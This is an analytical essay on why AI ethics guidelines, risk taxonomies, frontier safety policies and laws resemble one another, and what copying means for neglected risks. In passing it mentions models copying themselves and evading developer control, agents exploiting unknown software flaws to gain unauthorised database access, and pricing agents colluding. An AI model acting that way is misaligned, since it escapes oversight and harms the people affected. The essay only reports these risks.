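# Why AI risk frameworks copy one another and what that does to neglected risks

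## The documents in question and what copying means

An AI risk framework is any document that lists principles or risks for artificial intelligence and sets out a response to them. The term covers both a page of ethical values on a company's website and a state law with fines attached. Many kinds of organisations have written such documents since the mid-2010s. *The AI Index 2021 Report* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) reported 117 documents on AI principles from 2015 to 2020, a figure taken from the AI Ethics Lab in Boston. For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) searched for classifications of AI risk and found 74 documents.

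The same few principles recur across the ethics guidelines, and most company safety policies contain the same kind of trigger for extra safeguards. Different authors may have reached the same views independently, or they may have copied one another. The difference matters for neglected risks, because an author who copies someone else's list of risks also copies its omissions.

### Four families of document

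Ethics principles are short statements of the values that AI should respect, and most of them date from 2016 to 2020. Governments, professional bodies and international organisations wrote them, but private companies issued more than any other type of organisation, according to Zhang and colleagues. A typical public-sector example is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 mostly wealthy member countries. The OECD convened more than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities, who met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. A committee turned their paper into a draft, and ministers adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019. Its five principles concern inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including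 fairness and privacy; transparency; robustness and safety; and accountability. They address governments and anyone who develops, deploys or operates AI. An OECD Recommendation has no legal force, but countries that adhere to it make a political commitment, and the OECD expects them to do their best to implement it.

Risk taxonomies classify what can go wrong. Researchers write most of them, for other researchers and for auditors, regulators and companies that need a checklist. Nobody is required to follow them. The largest example is the March 2026 version of the AI Risk Repository, which a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) maintains. Slattery and colleagues extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents and sorted them into seven domains and 24 subdomains, from unfair discrimination to environmental harm. They started with an existing taxonomy, tried to sort the risks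 with it, and changed its categories until nearly everything that met their definition of a risk had a place.

Frontier safety frameworks, which came later, are developers' published policies for testing their most capable models for severe dangers and responding to the results. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, published the first, version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. The policy ranks models by AI Safety Level, and Anthropic placed its models of the time on level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without people. This is a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's abilities were about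 to exceed the security measures for its level. It wrote the policy voluntarily, for its own staff and the public. Later versions have since replaced the text, and *Published company policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists them up to 3.4. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies known to METR to have such a policy by December 2025.

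Legislators wrote the newest family, the frontier AI laws, from 2025 onwards. California enacted Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The statute applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These large developers must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. California now requires the type of document that Anthropic issued voluntarily in 2023. The legislators noted in the statute's findings that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, but that not all developers reported consistently and fully enough to protect the public.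 New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which John Bailey compares with California's in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Wording, categories and structure

Copying another framework can mean reusing its wording, its categories (which risks it lists) or its structure (how its parts work together, such as a threshold that triggers a safeguard).

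Suppose a hospital writes that its staff will stop using a diagnostic program if it misses more than two tumours in a hundred on a monthly test. A bank writes that it will withdraw a lending program if approval rates for men and women differ by more than five percentage points. The two rules share no sentences and address different harms, missed disease and discrimination, but they have the same structure: a measurement, a limit, and an action to take when the measurement crosses the limit.

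Real frameworks can also share a structure while only some of their risk categories overlap. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies, including Meta's and Google DeepMind's. Meta's policy covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while Google DeepMind's also covers harmful manipulation, automated machine learning research and misalignment, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions.

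A document can also borrow another's wording and little else. California's definition of an AI model and the OECD's current definition of an AI system both describe something machine-based that works "for explicit or implicit objectives", infers from its input how to generate outputs, and can "influence physical or virtual environments". So long a match is very unlikely to be chance. When the OECD revised its definition in November 2023, it added the point about implicit objectives and replaced "real" with "physical". The Californian text has both changes, so it probably derives from the revised version, though perhaps through another law that had borrowed the definition first. The two documents otherwise have little in common. The OECD text has no capability thresholds and no list of catastrophes.

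Categories are the hardest of these to compare, because authors sometimes use the same label for different risks or different labels for the same risk. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which for some authors means that a model may leak personal details from its training data and for others means freedom from government surveillance. Counting shared labels can therefore overstate or understate how similar two documents are.

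### Why likeness does not prove copying

Convergence means that documents become more alike over time, whatever the cause, and imitation is only one of the causes.

Companies may write similar frameworks because they face the same problem. The companies in METR's comparison build broadly similar models, and a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous whoever trained it. METR lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research as the most common threats in the policies. Some of that overlap would exist even if no company had read another's policy.

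Two frameworks may also be similar because they share a source. Anthropic modelled its safety levels loosely on the biosafety levels the US government uses for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. In its announcement of the policy, Anthropic (2023) also credited ARC Evals, which later became METR, with the framework that inspired its approach. A second company that took advice from ARC Evals could have produced something very close to Anthropic's policy without reading it.

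Regulation can also make frameworks similar. The Californian statute names ten topics that every large developer's framework must address, including capability thresholds, the security of unreleased models and the use of outside assessors. Companies that write to satisfy it will end up with similar headings. One of the ten topics is how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", which comes close to an instruction to look at what competitors do.

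Sometimes authors do imitate one another, and occasionally they are invited to. Anthropic hoped its policy would offer "useful inspiration" to policymakers, nonprofits and other companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) says that the Californian statute has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. An acknowledgement by the borrower, like Anthropic's to ARC Evals, is stronger evidence of copying than an outside observer's remark about influence, and both are stronger than resemblance alone.

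Diffusion is convergence that happens because earlier documents influence later authors, whether the pressure to follow comes from law, uncertainty or professional habit. It includes imitation, reliance on a shared source and compliance with a common rule, but not cases where authors independently reach similar solutions to the same problem.

A company that copies a well-tested safeguard may do better than one that invents its own, but copying makes agreement between frameworks weaker evidence about the risks. If twelve safety teams list biological weapons but eleven of them took the item from the twelfth, a regulator has something nearer to one judgement than to the twelve it would have if each team had studied the dangers itself. Many cases will lie in between, since a team can borrow a list and then check it against its own tests.

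### What makes a risk neglected

A risk is neglected when the documents give it little coverage relative to an independent estimate of its importance. Coverage has breadth, the share of documents that mention a risk, and depth, the share of those documents that treat it in detail. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) counts 267 US federal documents that mention the failure of governance to keep pace with AI. Of these, 107 give it good coverage, a depth of about 40 per cent.

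Numbers like these cannot show neglect without an estimate of each risk's importance, because authors often have good reasons to leave a risk out. It may be trivial, or it may be someone else's responsibility. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, dropped bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, all of which the first edition had covered. The aim was to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and to complement other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel. Anthropic likewise confined its 2023 policy to catastrophes and pointed to separate work on misinformation, bias and toxicity. It would be wrong to count either text as neglecting bias, since each left the subject to other work.

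The estimate of importance also cannot come from the documents themselves. If importance were measured by how often the documents mention a risk, the least mentioned risks would be the least important, and no risk could count as neglected. Slattery and colleagues recorded which risks their 74 documents contain, but state that they could not capture how likely or severe each one is. A separate study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), tries to estimate both. It used a Delphi survey, in which 272 experts rated the 24 risks of the MIT classification. Experts in a Delphi survey answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the others' reasons.

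The ratings are the best available measure, though they are not perfectly independent. The list of 24 was drawn from existing frameworks, so the survey would also omit any danger that every earlier author had missed. People who study AI risk for a living have probably also read many of the documents under examination, which may have influenced their sense of what matters.

### Catastrophic, agentic and multi-agent risk

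Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, and authors disagree widely about how large. In 2023, Anthropic gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. California's legislators settled on a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that does over $1 billion of damage to property. The two dollar figures differ by at least a factor of 100. California's casualty threshold also changed during drafting. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly describes a version of the bill that set it at more than 100 people. Saying that a framework "covers catastrophic risk" therefore means little without stating the threshold.

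Besides its size threshold, the Californian definition requires the harm to arise in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user. A medical chatbot whose bad advice killed 60 patients over a year would probably fall outside the definition, because the deaths would come from many incidents and fit none of the three descriptions. Drafters can widen such a list. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that a new draft of the federal FRONTIER Act adds a category for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system by itself trains a more powerful successor.

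Agentic risk is risk from AI systems that take many steps and act on other systems with little supervision. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, a person still decides what to do with it, but an agent with access to a company's files might delete the wrong ones before anyone looks. The Californian clause on conduct without meaningful human oversight covers the most extreme cases. Singer and colleagues refer to models that have already exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

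Multi-agent risk arises from interactions between AI agents and need not be present in any one of them. Slattery and colleagues trace it to the agents' incentives, which can lead to conflict or collusion, and to the structure of the system connecting them, which can allow one failure to set off others. For instance, two shops might each use a pricing agent told to maximise profit, and the agents might learn to keep prices high together although neither owner suggested it. Testing either agent alone might reveal nothing wrong.

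## What surveys of AI ethics guidelines found in common

So many organisations published AI ethics guidelines in the late 2010s that researchers began to survey them. The five main surveys reached a similar result, that most guidelines mention transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. Most of the guidelines date from 2017 to 2019, before any company had published a frontier safety framework, so the surveys are now mainly of historical interest. They are still relevant to copying because readers who want figures on how far AI ethics documents agree will usually start with them.

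### Five surveys and their counts

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) searched for documents containing ethical principles for AI in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, the languages they could read, and had found 84 by 23 April 2019. One researcher labelled the relevant passages. Two then used the ethics literature to help group the 1,180 labels that concerned ethical principles into eleven principles. None appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, meaning the avoidance of harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). Sustainability (14), dignity (13) and solidarity (6) were the least common. They concluded that a global convergence was emerging around the top five, although guideline writers disagreed substantially about what the principles meant.

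*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues, used a smaller sample of 36 prominent documents. According to *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2024), by Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, Fjeld's team kept the sample small so that readers could compare the documents side by side in a chart. The team grouped the contents into eight themes. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in all 36 documents, and even the two least common themes, human control of technology and the promotion of human values, each appeared in 69 per cent.

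*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) has the smallest sample, with 22 guidelines, all in English and none more than five years old. Hagendorff left out guidelines with a purely national scope, except those of the European Union, the United States and China. He also left out most company policies, except a few well known from the press. He counted an issue only if a guideline discussed it in at least one paragraph, unless the whole text was so short that it consisted of brief mentions. Privacy and fairness each appeared in 18 guidelines, accountability in 17, and transparency, safety and the common good in 16 each.

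Ienca and Vayena (2020), who had both co-written the 2019 survey, then prepared a larger one, *AI Ethics Guidelines*, for the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation. It reviewed 116 documents in seven languages, excluding those issued by intergovernmental bodies. Again, no principle appeared in every document, and the same five principles were the most common. Only 62 of the documents explicitly called for the protection of human rights.

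Corrêa and colleagues assembled the largest sample, 200 documents from 37 countries, written in or translated into English, Portuguese, French, German or Spanish. Ten researchers divided up the reading, and one team member then reviewed all 200 so that the same person had applied the categories throughout. The team found 17 groups of principles. Six appeared in more than half of the documents, and transparency appeared most often.

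| Survey | Documents | Transparency | Fairness | Safety or avoiding harm | Accountability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 87% | 81% | 71% | 71% | 56% |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 94% | 100% | 81% | 97% | 97% |
| Hagendorff | 22 | 73% | 82% | 73% | 77% | 82% |
| Ienca and Vayena | 116 | 87% | 84% | 72% | 68% | 64% |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | at least 78% | over 50% | 78% | over 50% | 69% |

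These percentages are not directly comparable. Privacy ranges from 56 to 97 per cent, but the gap between Jobin's and Fjeld's figures may reflect their choice of documents rather than different levels of concern about privacy. Fjeld's team chose prominent statements of general principle, which tend to mention a wide range of topics. Jobin's team also included specialised texts, such as a statement on AI in radiology and a paper on gender inclusion, where privacy may not be relevant. Hagendorff's paragraph rule lowers his figures relative to a survey that counts any mention. His sample also includes four annual reports by the research institute AI Now and two versions of one engineering association's guidelines, so two organisations account for six of his 22 documents.

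The surveyors also drew the boundaries between principles differently. Hagendorff counted explainability separately from transparency and found it in only 10 guidelines, while the other surveyors merged the two. These choices can change the counts a great deal, as they do for sustainability. Hagendorff has one row for "common good, sustainability, well-being", found in 16 of 22 guidelines, and another for the hidden costs of AI, such as energy use and low-paid data labelling, found in 2. Corrêa and colleagues report that only 4 per cent of the documents Hagendorff surveyed mention sustainability. They seem to have used the hidden-costs row from an earlier version of his paper, where the count was 1 in 21. The other row would have given a figure of more than 70 per cent.

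The percentages in the table don't measure convergence, because each is a single count of overlap. Corrêa and colleagues also looked at changes by year. The most cited principles in 2014 were fairness, reliability and dignity, and transparency was outside the top ten. Accountability led in 2017 and transparency in 2018. This suggests that attention moved from one principle to another, though the data for the early years come from very few documents. Jobin and colleagues found only one from 2014.

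### The same word for different demands

Authors who use the same word for a principle often want different things. Corrêa and colleagues compare two texts that endorse fairness. The Internet Society, a nonprofit, connects fairness with AI providing social and economic opportunities for all. New Zealand's AI Forum includes in fairness the requirement that AI systems do not unjustly harm people. A bank could meet the Forum's requirement by checking that its lending program treats every applicant properly, but that would do nothing for people in places where the bank does not lend, whom the Internet Society's principle would help.

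The guidelines vary at least as much on transparency. The Chinese company Tencent's 2018 framework calls for audits of algorithms and a right for individuals to know about the AI systems that affect them. A 2019 guide by the consultancy PwC recommends explanations suited to different groups, from data scientists to consumers, but the passage Corrêa and colleagues quote includes neither audits nor rights.

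Ienca and Vayena divide the calls for transparency into two kinds. The first is making an algorithm's workings understandable, which AI companies tended to favour. The second is openness in how people design and use AI, such as telling individuals what happens to their data, and it was more common among governments and non-governmental organisations. A city could publish the purpose, cost and data sources of a program that detects benefit fraud even if nobody could explain why it flagged a particular family. A company could give its engineers a full explanation of every output without ever telling customers that a machine had made the decision. A survey would record both the city's openness and the company's explainable algorithm under transparency.

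Guidelines also differ on who is accountable. Most hold developers responsible for their systems, but some extend responsibility to users or, as in a code by the software company Sage, to the algorithms themselves. Jobin and colleagues found the same disagreement, with some guidelines stating that only humans can be responsible.

The choice of principle also depends on the type of author. In the sample of Corrêa and colleagues, governments most often mention transparency (89.5 per cent of their documents), private companies reliability (87.5 per cent), and civil society groups fairness (88.2 per cent). Within the broad theme of justice, Jobin and colleagues found that companies wrote about discrimination much less often than about fairness or bias. Companies may have preferred those terms because discrimination has the clearest legal meaning of the three.

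Even authors who mean the same thing by each principle may rank the principles differently. Jobin and colleagues give the example of removing bias from a system by training it on larger and more diverse data, which is hard to reconcile with giving individuals more control over their data. Endorsing both fairness and privacy does not settle what a developer should do when the two conflict. The surveyors reported these differences, but a table of how often each principle appears leaves them out. Brent Mittelstadt made the gap between shared principles and shared practice central to his 2019 critique of AI ethics.

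### How coding by theme can create agreement

To count principles, researchers have to sort many different statements into a few categories, and broad categories produce high counts. Jobin and colleagues' justice and fairness category contains 16 codes, including bias, diversity, accessibility, consistency, redress and the possibility of challenging a decision. Suppose one author asks only for more varied training data and another asks only for a right of appeal. Both documents would count towards justice and fairness, so the two authors would appear to agree even though they made different demands.

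This effect could be strong enough to account for the whole figure that Jobin and colleagues found. If each of the 16 codes appeared in only one document in ten, independently of the others, about 81 per cent of documents (1 − 0.9^16) would contain at least one, which is the share they reported for the whole category. The real codes are certainly not independent, since an author who mentions bias will probably mention discrimination too, and some codes must be much more common than one in ten. The calculation still shows that a figure of 81 per cent is compatible with very little agreement on any particular demand, but not that the agreement on fairness is an illusion.

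The two categories with only one code, trust and dignity, appeared in 33 and 15 per cent of the documents, while the three with the most codes (justice and fairness, non-maleficence and transparency) all exceeded 70 per cent. Breadth cannot fully explain the differences, since privacy has only two codes and still appeared in 56 per cent, and responsibility, with four, reached 71 per cent. A popular subject may also attract a larger vocabulary, so its number of codes may partly result from its popularity. Because privacy has so few codes, it is probably the firmest case of shared concern among the top five, even though it appeared in the fewest documents of the five.

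To compare regions, Ienca and Vayena supplemented their reading with an automatic keyword search, and counted a theme as present if the text contained at least one match. Their codes for transparency include "communication" and "disclosure", and those for non-maleficence include "security" and "protection". A document that used one of these words in passing could therefore get the same score as one with a whole chapter on the subject.

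Grouping can also make rare concerns disappear. Corrêa and colleagues added new categories as they read, including children's rights, labour rights, education and truthfulness. But they added a category only if more than ten documents mentioned it and no existing category could hold it. A concern that appeared in eight of the 200 documents would have been put in a broader category or left out of the count. Solidarity was on their original list of principles but is missing from the final 17. Someone who compared their list with that of Jobin and colleagues might think that authors had stopped writing about solidarity, when Corrêa and colleagues had only rearranged the categories. This is a serious limitation for studying neglected risks, because few authors are likely to mention them.

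### Shared samples and shared categories

The similar results of the five surveys are less impressive because the surveyors did not work independently or on separate samples. Eighteen of the 22 guidelines Hagendorff reviewed are also on the list of Jobin and colleagues. Three of the other four appeared after Jobin's team had stopped searching, and the fourth is an earlier version of guidelines that the team included.

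The later surveys depend on the earlier ones more directly. Ienca and Vayena began their search with the collections of Jobin and Fjeld, among others, and sorted what they found into the eleven categories they had helped create the year before. They report that every code fitted, but this is a weak test of the categories because the broad ones can hold almost anything. The eleven principles also came out in the same order of frequency as in 2019, apart from ties. Corrêa and colleagues took their starting list of principles from past work and drew most of their documents from two public inventories. Hagendorff also used one of these, kept by the organisation AlgorithmWatch, to look for guidelines he had missed.

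Hagendorff applied a stricter rule than Jobin's team to many of the same texts and still found fairness and accountability in more than three-quarters of them. This is some reassurance that Jobin's team read the documents correctly, but it adds little to the evidence that organisations around the world agree, because both reviews covered largely the same organisations.

The guidelines also come mostly from a few countries. The United States and the United Kingdom account for about 40 per cent of the documents in each of the surveys by Jobin and colleagues, Ienca and Vayena, and Corrêa and colleagues, although Corrêa's survey is more than twice the size of Jobin's. Jobin and colleagues found no guidelines from any single African or South American country. Corrêa and colleagues found seven from Latin America, eleven from China and one from India.

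None of the survey teams searched in Chinese, Japanese, Hindi or Arabic, so documents in those languages could enter only in translation. Corrêa's sample has about a fifth as many ethics documents from China as from the United States. That ratio is unlikely to reflect what the two countries produced, since Chinese researchers published about 102,000 papers on AI in 2019 and Americans about 74,000. Corrêa's team also notes that its sample missed a body of African writing on AI ethics because that writing did not take the form of guidelines. Agreement among the documents the surveyors could find and read may therefore overstate agreement worldwide.

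The guidelines were not all independent. Jobin and colleagues found 17 of their 84 documents by following references in documents they already had, so some guidelines evidently cited others. The AI4People framework, which Hagendorff describes as a meta-analysis of principles, is in both his sample and Jobin's. A principle it repeated from an earlier guideline could therefore be counted twice. Hagendorff left out a book by the philosopher Paula Boddington because he judged that it merely repeated the Asilomar principles, a list published in 2017 by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. Jobin's team removed duplicates, but they did not count a document as a duplicate if it had borrowed content under a new title. Their method was designed to map what guidelines contained, and it cannot separate independent judgement from borrowing.

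### Principles with technical solutions

Hagendorff observed that the most frequent principles are those for which engineers have or can develop technical solutions. This explanation of the pattern requires neither moral agreement nor copying. Fairness can become a statistical test of whether a program treats two groups alike, and privacy can become a limit on how much a system reveals about any person in its data. He argued that accountability, explainability and safety are also comparatively easy to express mathematically. Concerns about care, welfare or the social setting of a technology are harder to express this way, and few guidelines included them.

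If he is right, many authors could have arrived at the same list because they had similar tools and training. Corrêa and colleagues suggest something similar about transparency. Research on interpreting machine learning models was already well established, and it is easier to express concern about a problem when you have some idea how to solve it.

Hagendorff's own counts only partly support the idea that guidelines favour problems with technical solutions. The common good, sustainability and well-being appear together in 16 guidelines, as many as safety, although nobody has a formula for the common good. Explainability, on which engineers have worked intensively, appears in only 10. The guidelines also make little use of the technical solutions. Only two of Hagendorff's 22 documents contain any technical explanation, and Corrêa and colleagues classified just 2 per cent of theirs as offering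 practical tools. The cause is also uncertain, because public concern about bias may have prompted both the guidelines and the software for detecting it. Testing the explanation would require knowing which solutions existed when each guideline was written, and Hagendorff did not collect that information.

### What Hagendorff found missing

Hagendorff also listed issues that the guidelines neglected. Hardly any of them discussed political abuse of AI, such as automated propaganda, deepfakes and election fraud. Almost none considered AI's hidden harms, including those from lithium mining, electronic waste and the working conditions of people who label data. Only two documents, the Montréal Declaration and AI Now's 2019 report, explicitly addressed democratic control of AI. None discussed machine consciousness or how industry funding affects academic research.

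He warned that his selection of documents had influenced the list. For example, the guidelines contain little about robots, but he had deliberately excluded guidelines on robotics. He thought there were good reasons for some omissions, but saw no excuse for ignoring political abuse or hidden costs.

Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* treated long-term danger differently in its 2019 preprint and its published version. In the preprint, he called it the "most striking aspect" that no guideline discussed existential threats or a malevolent artificial general intelligence, meaning a hostile AI with abilities as broad as a human's. In the published version, he gave artificial general intelligence as an example of a justifiable omission because the technology was "purely speculative", though he added that guidelines could consider prohibiting some lines of research. The guidelines had barely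 changed in the meantime, but he now thought the risk less important and so no longer counted their silence as neglect. Companies and legislators have since built whole frameworks around AI that escapes its developers' control, which weakens his justification.

The claim that no guideline discussed the subject is also too strong. Both versions of his sample include the Asilomar principles and OpenAI's Charter, which briefly address the dangers of highly advanced AI. Both documents are under 700 words, so a brief mention should have counted under his own rule.

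Corrêa and colleagues classified each document by the time scale of its concerns. Only about 2 per cent dealt mainly with long-term problems such as misaligned or superintelligent AI, while 47 per cent dealt with problems of existing systems and 52 per cent combined the two. The combined category is hard to interpret because it covers job losses, environmental damage and autonomous weapons as well as existential risk, so a document about retraining workers could fall into it. The figures therefore cannot show how many documents mentioned long-term risk.

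Newer counts, such as those in the MIT AI Risk Repository and the 2026 study of US federal documents, have replaced these surveys for measuring neglect. The federal study measures depth as well as breadth, which avoids the weakness of counting a topic as covered because of one keyword. The MIT team still took some of its categories from earlier work, as the later ethics surveys had done.

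## Why organisations imitate one another's frameworks

An organisation that needs an AI policy can usually borrow one that somebody else has written. Sociologists studied this kind of borrowing long before AI policies existed. Their best-known account is institutional isomorphism, the tendency of organisations in one field to become more alike under coercive, mimetic or normative pressure. A field is a recognised area of activity, including its competitors, suppliers, customers and regulators.

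DiMaggio and Powell, in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), argued that the state and the professions had replaced market competition as the main causes of bureaucracy's spread. They also argued that once a field has formed, managers' reasonable attempts to change their organisations paradoxically make them more alike.

Powell (2023) summarised the theory in a lecture also called *The Iron Cage Revisited*. Fierce competition can make organisations alike by itself, because those that perform badly disappear. Where competition is weaker, organisations in a well-structured field may still grow alike if they face common regulation, cannot predict what will succeed, or employ members of a profession that is actively defining its work. AI policies seem to fit this second case. A company is unlikely to go bankrupt because a competitor has better ethics guidelines, and if no harm occurs,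 it is hard to tell whether the guidelines prevented it.

### Law, uncertainty and professional training

Coercive pressure comes from organisations on which others depend, and from the expectations of wider society. A regulator can fine a company, a funder can withhold a grant and a customer can take its business elsewhere, so the company writes the policy they want. The resulting documents tend to share headings, definitions and thresholds with the rule behind them, and to appear soon after it. The frontier AI laws are an example, but the pressure can also be informal. In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to sign the same eight voluntary commitments on matters such as testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the commitments carried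 no penalties, but that the administration announced it would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities and "take decisive action".

Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. When managers do not understand a technology well, or are unsure what their policy should achieve, they may adopt the solution of an organisation that looks successful. They may copy it deliberately, or a new employee or consultant may bring it with them. Such borrowing leaves policies with categories and structures that no law required, and sometimes with parts that suit the original organisation better. A local newspaper with no radio station might, for instance, keep a broadcaster's clause on synthetic voices. *Policies in Parallel?* (Becker, Simon and Crum, 2025) reports that the AI guidelines of two public broadcasters, the BBC and Germany's Bayerischer Rundfunk, received wide attention at conferences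 and in trade publications. In separate fieldwork, one of the three researchers found that the guidelines had inspired other newsrooms.

Normative pressure comes from the professions. People with the same training learn the same idea of good work, and they spread it when they change jobs or meet at conferences. Two drafters may then write similar policies without having read each other's. The signs are a shared professional vocabulary, references to the same standards, and similarities between organisations that have employed the same people. In AI, one channel for this pressure is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It consults its members and publishes technical reports on implementing frontier safety frameworks, so safety staff at all six companies can work from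 the same guidance.

The Forum also shows that these pressures are hard to separate. Its members are competitors who can watch one another, and it wrote some of its reports partly to help companies keep their voluntary commitments. If two members' frameworks share a passage, the passage could have come from professional guidance, imitation of a rival or a promise to a government, and often it will have come from more than one of these.

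### Text written to be copied

Some specialists write risk descriptions for other people to reuse. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (Gipiškis et al., 2024) catalogues ways such systems can cause harm and measures against them. Gipiškis and colleagues expressly permit anyone to copy the text into other documents, and they put the catalogue in the public domain to make that easier. They intended it for people who write safety standards, among others.

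DiMaggio and Powell's three pressures mostly explain why an organisation would want to borrow, so they don't describe this case very well. Powell later suggested two mechanisms missing from their 1983 paper: proselytising, in which people champion an idea and broadcast it, and convening, in which they bring others together and set the agenda. Offering a catalogue for reuse is close to proselytising. The drafting is already done, and a committee short of time may use the text because it is there.

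Copying from a public-domain catalogue of risks could reduce neglect or spread it. A committee that would have listed six familiar risks might find twenty more in the catalogue, each with a usable description, but it would also inherit the catalogue's omissions. Nobody is legally required to name the source of public-domain text, so readers of several standards that copy the catalogue may not notice that the standards share a source. Permission to copy the text is not evidence that anyone has done so, and somebody would have to find its passages in later documents to show that.

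### Newsroom guidelines after ChatGPT

Becker and colleagues applied the theory to the AI guidelines of news organisations. They chose twelve countries where they knew of at least one such guideline by August 2023, and emailed 207 organisations. Most never replied, and ten had a policy but refused to share it. The sample contained 52 documents: 33 from the web, eight from the organisations and eleven from other sources, including contacts inside newsrooms. The sample is weighted heavily towards Western Europe and North America. Eleven documents are from Germany, one is from Brazil and one is from India.

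Three researchers first coded every document for 15 characteristics. Two coders then independently coded another 35 characteristics and disagreed on only 68 of 1,820 decisions. The coding is therefore fairly reliable, although the team had to read 31 of the documents in machine translation.

| Feature of the guideline | Documents (of 52) |
|---|---|
| Requires openness about the use of AI | 47 |
| Lists permitted uses | 45 |
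| Requires human supervision | 44 |
| Lists prohibited uses | 35 |
| Mentions data privacy | 28 |
| Mentions the protection of sources | 28 |
| Mentions algorithmic bias | 19 |
| Mentions dependence on technology companies | 5 |
| Mentions a way of enforcing the guideline | 4 |

The researchers could date 33 of the guidelines. Four appeared in 2020 and 2021, and the other 29 in the first seven months of 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. (The article's text puts all 33 in 2023, but its own chart shows the four earlier ones.) ChatGPT very probably prompted many newsrooms to write a policy, but the dates do not show where they got the content.

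The evidence that the documents are similar in content is harder to judge. Becker and colleagues called a feature homogeneous if more than 60 per cent of the documents agreed on it, and almost two-thirds of the features passed. This is a low bar, because a feature that a document either has or lacks can fail only if between 40 and 60 per cent of the documents have it. Omitting the same feature also counts as agreement, so the 48 guidelines with no enforcement mechanism are part of the evidence for homogeneity, even though newsrooms can omit the same thing without having read one another's policies.

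Of the 52 guidelines, 47 require openness and 44 require supervision, which is better evidence of a common core. CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism*, a more recent review by a research centre on news and technology, also lists openness, human supervision and the checking of outputs as the priorities of newsroom policies. The guidelines agree less on the details. Of the 47 that require openness, 39 do not specify how a newsroom should tell readers it has used AI, and the other eight variously use bylines, endnotes, text boxes and registers. Only 34 of the 52 require a person to check AI-assisted text every time. *Local Differences, Global Lessons* (Kaffee, Atanasova and Rogers, 2025), a study of the AI policies of news organisations and universities, emphasises how much policies vary within a single sector. The agreement and the variation could both be real, since newsrooms may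 copy a list of topics and then decide for themselves what to do about each.

Differences between countries and between types of organisation also remained. Of the 39 privately funded organisations, 30 listed both permitted and prohibited uses of AI, compared with 4 of the 13 publicly funded ones. Public media paid more attention to human control of the algorithms themselves. News agencies allowed AI at more stages of their work than other organisations did. Protecting sources was mainly a Scandinavian concern, though Canadian and American outlets also raised it often. British, Dutch and Swiss outlets wrote most about bias. The groups are too small for statistical tests, and a difference between two countries may reflect only one or two newsrooms.

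Becker and colleagues think that imitation under uncertainty probably explains much of the similarity between newsrooms' guidelines, but they acknowledge that they could not prove it. They studied the guidelines at one point in time and did not measure whether they had become more alike. They also note that journalists in many countries already valued accuracy, independence and openness, and may have produced similar guidelines by applying these values to the same technology. In background conversations, they learned that some newsrooms kept their guidelines private because they feared looking amateurish next to their peers. This supports the imitation theory because it shows that these newsrooms cared how others would judge them, though it does not show that they copied anything.

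### Policy on paper and policy in practice

Decoupling means adopting a policy on paper while practice stays largely the same. The idea comes from *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), which tries to explain why organisations have so many rules and departments that seem to have little effect on their work. It argues that organisations adopt these structures to look legitimate, and it calls the underlying beliefs about how a proper organisation should operate "myths". Such a belief may be true, but an organisation gains from conforming to it whether or not it helps with the work. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson) explains that each organisation that conforms makes the belief harder for the next one to question.

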